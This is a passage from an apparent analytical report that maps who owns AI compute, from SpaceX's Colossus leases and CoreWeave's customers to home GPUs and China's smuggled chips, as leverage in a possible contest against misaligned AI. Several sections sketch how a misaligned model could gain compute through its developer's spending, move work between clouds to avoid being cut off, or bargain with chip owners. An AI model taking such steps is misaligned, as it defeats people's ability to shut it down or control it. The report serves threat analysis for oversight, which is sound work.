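New Carlisle uses the most power but ranks third in compute because its Trainium2 chips provide less compute per megawatt, about 790 H100e compared with about 1,240 at Abilene.

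Abilene had about 250,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Its compute has since quadrupled, and Oracle now has more than half as much there as OpenAI used worldwide eleven months earlier. Larger sites are under construction. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million H100e at that site by the end of 2028, again with Oracle as owner and OpenAI as user.

Concentration makes a shutdown easier, since a few people at one site could stop a million H100e. It would also leave a faction with fewer places to defend or take over. Colossus 2 is a more complicated case because models from competing developers share the site.

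### How Colossus passed to a rival

Elon Musk's xAI built two data centers in Memphis for its own model, Grok. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e by September 2024, making it the largest known AI data center at the time, and about 280,000 by the end of 2025. Colossus 2 had another 280,000 by then and doubled in size by April 2026. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026.

On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1. The deal would provide more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts within the month, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Two weeks later, SpaceX revealed the price in the documents for its stock market listing, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both sites, with a reduced fee in May and June. Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice.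 The full rate comes to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its cloud computing in 2025.

SpaceX's final prospectus put the total at about 325,000 GPUs, roughly 105,000 more than Anthropic had announced for Colossus 1 (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). If the extra GPUs resemble those that SpaceX agreed to rent to Google, they are equivalent to about 265,000 H100e, which brings the total to nearly 550,000 H100e. SpaceX's AI division was using only about 615,000 H100e in total at the end of 2025. Anthropic was paying roughly $3 an hour for each H100e, more than twice the median price that Epoch AI assumed for Meta's rentals.

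SpaceX gave up so much partly for money, and perhaps also because Colossus 1 had become less useful for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2 instead. Chips that one developer can't easily combine with the rest of its fleet may be worth more to a competitor with separate work to run on them.

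By October, the agreement had grown, and Anthropic had committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrived, which it expected in December. SpaceX also rents to Google and to the AI developer Reflection AI, which pays $150 million a month (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

When compute moves from one competitor to another, the gap between them changes by twice the amount moved. When SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, Anthropic gained about 280,000 H100e and SpaceX lost the same amount, so the gap changed by about 560,000. SpaceX has since replaced some of that compute by expanding Colossus 2.

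The managers of two competing companies arranged this transfer for ordinary commercial reasons, and the chips were due to change users within weeks. A misaligned AI that could spend its developer's money, or persuade the people who spend it, might gain compute in the same way without hacking a data center. The company renting out the chips might see only a large new order.

### What a landlord can do

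The owner of rented chips can end the contract, close the developer's accounts or cut the power. Ending the contract is the slowest option, and the exit terms of Anthropic's four largest known cloud contracts differ widely. The SpaceX terms in the table come from Cape Fear Advisors, and the other three sets come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Landlord | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Exit terms |
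|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | either side may give 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall; no cancellation unless Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it |
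| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | no cancellation except for Microsoft's breach or for capacity it has not delivered |

SpaceX has the clearest right to leave. Musk said in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. Under the original terms, SpaceX could have given notice from about August 2026 and left by early November. The amended terms prevent it from leaving before early April 2027. Even without that delay, a 90-day notice period could be far too long if a contest lasted weeks.

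Closing accounts is much faster. The operator's staff could revoke the tenant's credentials, stop its jobs and clear its data. This is the most useful option for people who want to bargain, since they could then offer the chips to another faction. But it works only as long as the tenant's model hasn't taken control of the access software from the staff.

People can cut the power without relying on that software if they can reach the electrical equipment and operate it by hand. But a complete shutdown at Colossus 2 would stop SpaceX's and Cursor's work along with Anthropic's. No faction could use the chips, and the owner would need to make the software safe before offering the chips to anyone.

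Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave all now have contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they could take compute from one faction and give it to the other. Estimates put OpenAI about 553,000 H100e ahead of Anthropic at the end of 2025. Moving 280,000 H100e, about the size of Colossus 1, from OpenAI to Anthropic would have erased that lead, because the transfer would have lowered OpenAI's total and raised Anthropic's by the same amount.

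### What holds a landlord back

A cloud provider that cut off a paying customer without good grounds could face a large claim for damages. The risk of a lawsuit matters most early on, when the evidence of misalignment is ambiguous and the provider's lawyers would probably want more. Once the provider's managers believed an AI was trying to seize control, a lawsuit would be a minor concern.

Lost revenue would be an immediate cost to the chips' owners. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the unnamed customer behind 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $5 billion. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the cloud division's backlog of signed orders.

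In June, SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could manage without Anthropic because AI chips were scarce and other customers would readily take the capacity. But SpaceX was explaining why it did not have to publish the contracts, so it had a reason to play down its dependence. Google and Reflection AI together agreed to pay it about $1.07 billion a month, roughly a third of what Anthropic will pay at full delivery. SpaceX could probably find new customers, but perhaps not quickly at the same price.

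The companies that rent chips to AI developers also have other ties to them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in Anthropic, compete with it and use its models (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). They might want the chips back to compete with Anthropic, but they would lose money on their investments if they crippled it. Their use of its models could create a more serious problem. If Amazon's engineers relied on Claude, Anthropic's model, to maintain the software that controls access to Amazon's machines, they would need to replace Claude before they could safely cut off Anthropic's access.

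The hardest limit to overcome on a cloud company's power to shut down a model is that the model can run on several clouds. Anthropic has built software that distributes its work among Trainium chips, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs at different cloud companies, to lower costs and depend less on any one supplier. A misaligned Claude that controlled this software could move its most important work away from a cloud company that turned against it. If Amazon had cut Anthropic off from all of Amazon's machines at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have kept about half of its compute, mostly at Google.

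To remove a model completely, the companies that rent out the chips would have to act together. Each would lose revenue, and any that didn't join could end up with the developer's business. They would also have to share evidence with competitors, perhaps within hours. Governments could order them all to act at once, but that would take time too.

A partial cut-off could still matter, because the chip shortage that helps a supplier find new customers also makes it hard for a developer to replace the chips it loses. In the third quarter, Anthropic's payments to SpaceX equaled about half of its $9.9 billion bill for compute and infrastructure, though SpaceX supplied a smaller share of the chips because its prices are high. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that either company can end the SpaceX agreements before the long-term capacity meant to replace them arrives. Another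 $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either include termination rights or depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of that to come due by the end of September 2027.

### Plans for data centers of their own

Anthropic is trying to rely less on the big cloud companies. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and places them in dedicated buildings that partners operate. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first of these buildings opened in 2026. The article puts the rent over the plan's five-year leases at $125.2 billion and names Broadcom as the largest financial backer, with up to $42 billion.

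Anthropic would own little of this. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The plan replaces a cloud company with several smaller counterparties: a chip lessor, a building owner and an operator such as Fluidstack. The operator's staff could still shut a site down, but the operator would have no competing AI business to protect, and Anthropic might be its only customer there.

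OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. In August 2026, it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). At full size, the campus would have more than five times the power capacity that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy* reports that the two companies have discussed installing about 300 megawatts of chips that OpenAI designed itself. If OpenAI owned those chips and ran their software, SB Energy could cut the power but couldn't block OpenAI's access by closing a customer account.

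Some of Anthropic's planned sites would have their own gas-fired power plants. If such a plant were the site's only source of electricity, a utility could not shut the site down by disconnecting it from the grid. Someone would have to stop the generators or cut off the gas supply.

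## CoreWeave, other small clouds and private hardware

CoreWeave and the owners that Epoch AI doesn't list by name held about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, a fifth of the world's installed stock. None of these owners is a hyperscaler or one of the five leading AI developers, but many are cloud companies whose biggest customers often are. That may make their chips harder for people to bargain with than they first appear.

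### CoreWeave's capacity

CoreWeave reports its size as electrical power, counting data centers already running as "active" and adding sites it has signed for but not yet opened to get "contracted" power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists 0.85 gigawatts of active power around the end of 2025. By the end of June 2026, CoreWeave had 1.5 gigawatts active and about 3.7 contracted (CoreWeave, 2026). *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives September figures of over 1.7 gigawatts active and over 4.6 contracted.

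At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had about 1,000 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, 1.7 gigawatts would give it 1.7 million H100e. If the capacity it has added since is as efficient as the Abilene campus, the total is closer to 1.9 million. Either figure is more than OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

The remaining 2.9 gigawatts of contracted power would be no use in a contest that lasted weeks. CoreWeave added only about 200 megawatts of active power in the third quarter and kept its year-end forecast at just over 1.85 gigawatts. More than 1.3 gigawatts of the contracted power is outside the United States, in countries including India, Indonesia and Spain, whose governments would also have a say over the sites.

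### Who has reserved CoreWeave's chips

Customers who commit in advance provided 98% of CoreWeave's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sean (2026), in *Customer Concentration, Explained*. Two customers accounted for 30% and 24% of the $3.66 billion in third-quarter revenue. A year earlier, one customer accounted for 67%.

CoreWeave labels these customers with letters in its filings and warns that a letter can refer to different companies in different periods. For the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave (2026) reported shares of 45% and 20% for its top two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta or Anthropic could have replaced one of them by the third quarter, since both signed new contracts during the year.

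The published contracts also show how much CoreWeave depends on AI developers. In mid-2025, CoreWeave (2025) listed OpenAI contracts worth $11.9 billion and $4 billion. Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue* (2025) adds another $6.5 billion from OpenAI. With Meta's $14.2 billion contract, these total $36.6 billion, about two thirds of CoreWeave's $55.6 billion backlog of signed orders that September. The two companies' share of the backlog was smaller than that because CoreWeave had already delivered some of this work, but the total also excludes Microsoft's contracts.

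In March 2026, CoreWeave still owed customers $98.8 billion of services. It expected to deliver 36% of that by March 2028, another 39% in the following two years, and the remaining quarter by 2033.

In November 2025, CoreWeave (2025) told investors it still had more than a gigawatt of contracted power to sell. But only about 590 megawatts of its capacity was running at the end of September, so most of the unsold gigawatt must have been at unfinished sites. On CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Michael Intrator described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out", and finance chief Nitin Agrawal said several customers wanted each GPU that came online.

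CoreWeave's older GPUs become available for running models when their first contracts expire, according to Futurum Group's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* (2026). They probably don't stay idle for long, because CoreWeave's managers report that prices for its two older generations of GPUs were 30% to 50% higher in the third quarter than in the second. CoreWeave also has the right to resell some reserved capacity, but its accounts don't give the amount.

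Some companies that reserve chips have no frontier model. Caterpillar plans to train models for construction machines on CoreWeave's hardware, and the trading firms Flow Traders and IMC develop trading models there. The defense contractor Leidos is working with CoreWeave on AI for military and intelligence agencies. CoreWeave's 98% figure combines these customers with OpenAI.

CoreWeave also runs and sells access to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Annual bookings for this service grew from $1 million to more than $100 million within months, and CoreWeave expected them to reach at least $250 million by the end of 2026. Bookings of $250 million would be less than 2% of CoreWeave's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

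### Who could take the chips back

CoreWeave's staff run the software that assigns its machines, so they could close a customer's account as quickly as a hyperscaler could. CoreWeave also leases data centers from other developers, and the owners of those buildings could cut the power. It expected to open its first self-built data center late in 2026.

If CoreWeave cut off a customer, that customer might already have moved some of its work elsewhere. In the second quarter, CoreWeave launched a private fiber link to Google Cloud and software for managing AI work across several clouds.

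CoreWeave's finances make it harder for the company to turn against a large customer. It had $46.9 billion of debt in September, and its quarterly interest of $846 million was more than twice its adjusted operating income. Customers paid $2.1 billion in advance during the quarter, and Intrator expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over the next three months. Intrator also expected customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia to provide most of the capital CoreWeave needs in 2027, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026).

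If CoreWeave cut off its largest customer, it could lose nearly a third of its revenue and perhaps the prepayments that finance its next data centers. Google could absorb such a loss for much longer. Nvidia would also have influence over the decision, because it supplies the chips and owns close to 13% of CoreWeave, as Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026) reports.

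### Nebius, Nscale and the next neoclouds

The other neoclouds are much smaller. Intrator said in August, citing unnamed third-party estimates, that CoreWeave had added more power in one quarter than any other neocloud operated in total. CoreWeave added nearly 500 megawatts, so if he is right, each competitor had at most 500,000 to 600,000 H100e in mid-2026. However, CoreWeave had an interest in looking large. The comparison also probably leaves out sites such as Abilene, which Crusoe developed but where Oracle owns the chips.

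Epoch AI names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda as the other major neoclouds and says there are at least dozens more. The larger ones show the same dependence on a few big customers:

- Nebius got 33% of its third-quarter revenue from one customer. Zacks reports that Meta has committed $12 billion to it under a five-year contract, with deliveries from 2027, and may take up to $15 billion more. Nebius also has a long-term contract with Microsoft.
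- Nscale has promised Microsoft 200,000 GB300 GPUs, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). That is equivalent to about 500,000 H100e, but the index lists the project among those still at the announcement or installation stage in July 2026.
- Lambda announced a multibillion-dollar contract with Microsoft in November 2025.

Voltage Park is much smaller, with 24,000 GPUs of the H100's generation.

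Chips that a hyperscaler rents from a neocloud don't always run frontier models. Microsoft sublets some of its neocloud capacity to its own customers. A GPU could therefore belong to Nscale, appear to users as part of Microsoft's cloud and run a model from OpenAI or from a small business. Staff at either Nscale or Microsoft could stop the work, but Nscale's staff might not know which AI they were stopping.

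### Businesses and research institutes

Unlisted owners other than CoreWeave held about 3.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Subtracting the 0.3 to 1.6 million probably smuggled into China leaves 1.6 to 2.9 million. Epoch AI does not estimate neoclouds' share of this. If that share was 60%, businesses, research institutes and national projects together had roughly 0.6 to 1.2 million H100e.

Few business holdings are publicly known. Tesla's Cortex cluster is an exception, with about 66,000 H100e. The French AI developer Mistral recently brought 13,800 Grace-Blackwell GPUs (about 35,000 H100e) into service. Companies that buy their own machines often do so for privacy or control, so they have little reason to publish the details.

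Research institutes are easier to count because they announce their supercomputers, and they have surprisingly little compute. Air Street Press' index tracks about 461,000 running GPUs of the H100's generation. The five largest company-owned systems hold all but 80,000, and Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has 23,536 of the remaining 80,000. The index also includes 41,208 older A100s, worth about 13,000 H100e. Even if research institutes owned every system outside those top five, they would have about 93,000 H100e.

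The index covers only Nvidia chips. El Capitan, a supercomputer at the US government's Lawrence Livermore laboratory, adds about 44,000 AMD processors, each with roughly an H100's rated speed. Even with El Capitan included, the large research machines make up less than 1% of the world's stock. Many universities have smaller clusters that the index misses, but it would take hundreds of them to raise that share much. Two planned systems at Argonne, another US government laboratory, would add more, with 110,000 Grace-Blackwell GPUs between them, or about 280,000 H100e.

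### Gaming cards and home computers

The world total of 20 million H100e covers data center chips and leaves out home computers. In early 2024, Nvidia put the number of PCs and workstations with its RTX graphics cards at more than 100 million. The RTX 3060, a popular mid-range card from 2021, can perform about 102 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If that card is typical, the total is:

100 million × 102 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 5.2 million H100e

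This estimate could be a few times too high or too low, since newer cards are much faster and many older laptops are slower. If it is right, the total would match Google's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

Researchers use consumer hardware. Air Street Press projects that the RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, will get 6,557 mentions in AI papers published in 2026, compared with 9,823 for the H100 and H200. It projects 998 mentions for Apple's chips, found mostly in consumer Macs, which is about twice as many as for AMD's. But most of these papers probably describe experiments that fit on one or a few machines.

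Large models don't fit on a single consumer graphics card. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it would take 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or 84 RTX 3060s with 12 gigabytes each, before allowing for working memory. H100s in one server exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes per second. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second is 360,000 times slower.

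Suppose 84 households each held one slice of the model. To produce each word or part of a word, their computers would have to pass intermediate results through all 84 homes in turn. At 30 milliseconds per hop, that would take about 2.5 seconds, so a 100-word paragraph would take more than four minutes. The households could raise total output by processing many requests at once, but each response would still be very slow. Home computers are better at running small models. A 12-gigabyte graphics card can hold a model of about 20 billion parameters compressed to 4 bits each.

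Millions of owners would also have to act together. The best precedent is Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. It grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million early in the COVID-19 pandemic. A million RTX 3060s would provide about 52,000 H100e, less than a fifth of Colossus 1 at the end of 2025. Folding@home also had an easier task, because each computer could work on its own piece of a simulation without waiting for the others.

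### Training over the internet

Training normally needs fast links too. Each group of chips works on different examples, and all the groups then combine their corrections to the model before the next step. For a model with 10 billion parameters, each group's corrections take up about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Uploading that over the home connection above would take more than two hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

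Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method, published in 2023, lets each group of chips train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares the overall change in its copy of the model. In a test with eight groups, it worked as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The models in that test were small, with at most 400 million parameters.

In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Up to 14 servers on three continents, each with eight H100s, took part at once. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations (6 × parameters × tokens), roughly 1/300 of outside estimates for GPT-4. In 2026, a group of internet participants finished Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that run took about eight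 times as many operations as INTELLECT-1, or about 1/40 of the estimates for GPT-4.

These projects show that owners can train a model together without sharing a data center. They matter more for small clouds and universities than for households, because INTELLECT-1 ran on data center servers that each had enough memory to hold the whole model during training. People who controlled a dozen scattered clusters could use the same methods to improve a model they trusted, though probably not fast enough to catch a leading AI faction during a short contest.

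### Independent owners, committed chips

If a small cloud company rents chips to OpenAI, those chips would be on the side of OpenAI's model at the start of a contest, even though the cloud company owns them. Chips that serve a manufacturer or a university would start outside the leading AI developers' fleets, so their holders could offer them to either side without first cutting off a frontier model.

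A rough calculation shows how much this matters. CoreWeave's top two customers brought in 65% of its revenue in early 2026. Suppose they used the same share of its compute, that other neoclouds were equally committed to AI developers and hyperscalers, and that neoclouds owned 60% of the unlisted compute outside China. Then the uncommitted part at the end of 2025 was:

- 35% of CoreWeave's 0.85 million H100e, or 0.3 million
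- 61% of the 1.6 to 2.9 million held by unlisted owners outside China, or 1.0 to 1.8 million

That gives 1.3 to 2.1 million H100e, about a third to a half of the 4 million that CoreWeave and the unlisted owners held. The figure could be too low because dozens of small neoclouds may rent mainly to small businesses, or too high because AI developers that bring in less than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue don't appear in its customer table.

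Even 2 million H100e would be hard to bargain with when spread over dozens of clouds and many businesses and laboratories. CoreWeave's managers could transfer hundreds of thousands of H100e with one decision. Someone would have to persuade hundreds of owners to assemble the same amount from university clusters and company server rooms, and an AI faction could make each owner a separate offer.

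## China: chips at home, rented abroad and smuggled

China holds more AI compute than any other country except the United States. Its official share of the installed stock was 5% at the end of 2025, or about 1.16 million H100e. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which together could more than double it.

### What Chinese companies own

US export controls explain the odd mix of Nvidia chips in China. Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide. When the US restricted it, Nvidia designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower chip-to-chip connections. The US restricted those a year later, so Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 1.5 million H20s sold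 to China before the US stopped those sales too, in April 2025. Together they equal only 224,000 H100e. Older Nvidia models and a few AMD chips bring legal imports to about 460,000 H100e.

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, supplied the other 700,000 H100e. About half of its 1.25 million chips were the Ascend 910B and half the faster 910C. Epoch AI found that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as China's main source of AI compute. Epoch's count for China includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, so it leaves out smaller Chinese designers. ChinaTalk attributes another 200,000 H100e to them, led by Alibaba's chip division with about 70,000.

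H100e ratings probably understate what the H20 can do and overstate what Huawei's chips can do. The H20 has unusually fast memory for its arithmetic speed, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving a finished model to users. Huawei's chips tend to fall short of their ratings because their software is much less mature than Nvidia's. According to Epoch AI, the developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's own engineers on hand, but never completed a training run and went back to Nvidia. In a contest, China's chips would therefore be more useful for running copies of an existing model than for training a better one.

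### Compute and electrical power

Chinese data centers need much more electricity for the same amount of compute, as three sites show. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers Huawei's own campus in Inner Mongolia, its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a larger campus in the same region, and its *Alibaba Zhangbei* covers a site near Beijing with Nvidia chips. The last column is compute divided by power.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Chips | Power for computing | Compute (H100e) | H100e per megawatt |
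|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab | possibly ByteDance | Huawei | 221 MW | 123,000 | about 560 |
| Horinger | Huawei | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | about 480 |
| Zhangbei | Alibaba | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | about 190 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | Nvidia | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | about 1,180 |

Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute, partly because Huawei's manufacturing is less advanced. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists Huawei's 910C at about 1,140 billion 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 1,413 billion for Nvidia's H100 and 2,250 billion for the newer B200. But the least efficient site in the table uses an American chip, the H20. Nvidia had to limit the H20's arithmetic speed to comply with export rules, and the chip still draws a lot of power.

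These ratios imply that China's share of the power is about twice its share of the compute, so counting its AI data centers by electrical capacity would make its compute look about twice as large as it is. Chinese-owned chips might average 450 H100e per megawatt, slightly less than Horinger because so many of them are H20s, and everyone else's might average 900, about the same as OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. At those rates, China's 1.16 million H100e would need 2.6 gigawatts out of a world total of 23.5, or 11%.

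Horinger is growing slowly by American standards. Huawei began clearing the land in October 2023 and had one building running by June 2025, with 19,000 H100e. Two more buildings brought the site to 81,000 H100e by August 2026. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to open around the end of the year and projects 141,000 H100e at the site for early 2028. Ulanqab could reach 388,000 H100e in the second half of 2027, about a third of what Colossus 2 has now.

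DeepSeek is also planning a site in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the company wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips there, for running models rather than training them. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so 160,000 would provide roughly 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has today. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so DeepSeek may have to wait.

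### Chips rented abroad

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many chips Chinese companies rent overseas. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that the number is between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The lower bound comes from rentals that journalists have reported. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and removed sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that American frontier labs use left 11 million, and adjusting for owners that Epoch doesn't list left about 9 million.

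The upper bound is unrealistically high because it counts all the compute available to rent after the frontier labs took theirs. China could reach it only if every other cloud customer in the world had none. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000. ChinaTalk's simulation gives a median of about 1.03 million, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds up known and suspected projects, then multiplies the total to allow for undiscovered rentals.

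The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's model is a cluster in Johor, in southern Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and Oracle. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's planned capacity on five- to seven-year contracts. It also describes a $1.2 billion agreement between Tencent and a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s, or about 38,000 H100e.

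Chinese developers seem able to use this compute for large training runs. Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk doubts that such runs are practical because of the delay in sending data between China and the overseas sites. But the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside one building, so its distance from China should matter little once the training data have arrived. Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models there and take them home.

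Such rentals were generally legal at the time. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that if Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, lost all access to overseas computing power, it would expect the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more.

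An owner in Malaysia or Japan who lost a Chinese customer under the rule could rent the same machines to someone else, quite possibly an American AI developer, so the rule doesn't reduce the number of chips available worldwide. Strict enforcement might move several hundred thousand H100e from Chinese users to others. In a contest, the Chinese government could not count on rented chips, because foreign owners and governments control them.

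### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips are inside China, where no American company or court can easily reach them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, equal to more than half of what Chinese companies had acquired officially. ChinaTalk's median estimate is 452,000.

Epoch AI estimated the smuggled total in two ways, from exports and from sales in China. For the first, it added up chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, about 282,000 H100e, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, and got about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of black market dealers by the amount each probably sold, and got about 700,000. The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch assumes is anywhere from 10% to 80%.

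Two cases account for nearly 90% of the reported total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, says Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The missing chips may not all have gone there, and neither case is proven.

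Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though mismatched records can have innocent causes. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e, a little over a quarter of Epoch's median estimate. Some of these servers could be the ones missing from Megaspeed, so adding the two figures could count the same servers twice.

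Malaysia introduced its own export controls on American AI chips in 2025. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* describes the June 2026 seizure of 72 servers. The servers were worth about 0.4% of the gap in the customs records.

Adding up the sources gives a rough total for the compute that Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025:

| Source | H100e | In China's official 5%? |
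|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 700,000 | yes |
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | yes |
| Other Chinese chips | 200,000 | no |
| Smuggled chips | 450,000–660,000 | no |
| Chips rented abroad | 670,000–1,030,000 | no |

The total is between 2.5 and 3.1 million, of which 1.8 to 2.0 million is in China. The range covers only the differences between central estimates, so the true uncertainty is wider. ChinaTalk's total is 2.8 million, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second analyst at ChinaTalk worked backward from the compute that China's AI industry would need to train and serve its models and also got 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't compare numbers until they had finished, but the second says the method involves a lot of guesswork and accepts that both estimates could be wrong.

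### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

The growth of the AI compute inside China will depend largely on Huawei's production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Their combined computing power would be about 880,000 H100e, more than that of all the 910Bs and 910Cs that Chinese customers had bought by the end of 2025. Nvidia should produce about 23 million H100e in 2026, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's.

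Memory is Huawei's main constraint. To produce each word, a language model must read its weights from memory, and leading AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to do this quickly. Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply Nvidia with HBM. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, just before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to run out in 2026.

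Huawei is getting around the shortage partly by using slower memory, which Chinese factories can make in quantity. Half of its 2026 output will probably be a version of the Ascend 950 with this memory. Another 430,000 chips will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM, nearly all of it from CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer.

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made HBM alone, it would make about 1 million H100e in 2028, according to Epoch AI. That is about 1% of Nvidia's expected production that year, and hardly more than Huawei's own in 2026, when it still has other memory to use. The forecast assumes that CXMT multiplies its HBM production and that Huawei gets about two thirds of it, with Alibaba, Baidu and other chip designers competing for the rest. With ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese factories could supply, Huawei would make about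 11 million H100e in 2028, but Epoch considers a flow that large implausible. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could reach 12 to 18 million in 2030.

Huawei does better when measured by memory speed. Its 2028 output would equal 2.8 million H100s on this measure, about 3% of Nvidia's output. This may be the more relevant figure for a contest between running copies of models, because memory speed often limits how fast a copy can work.

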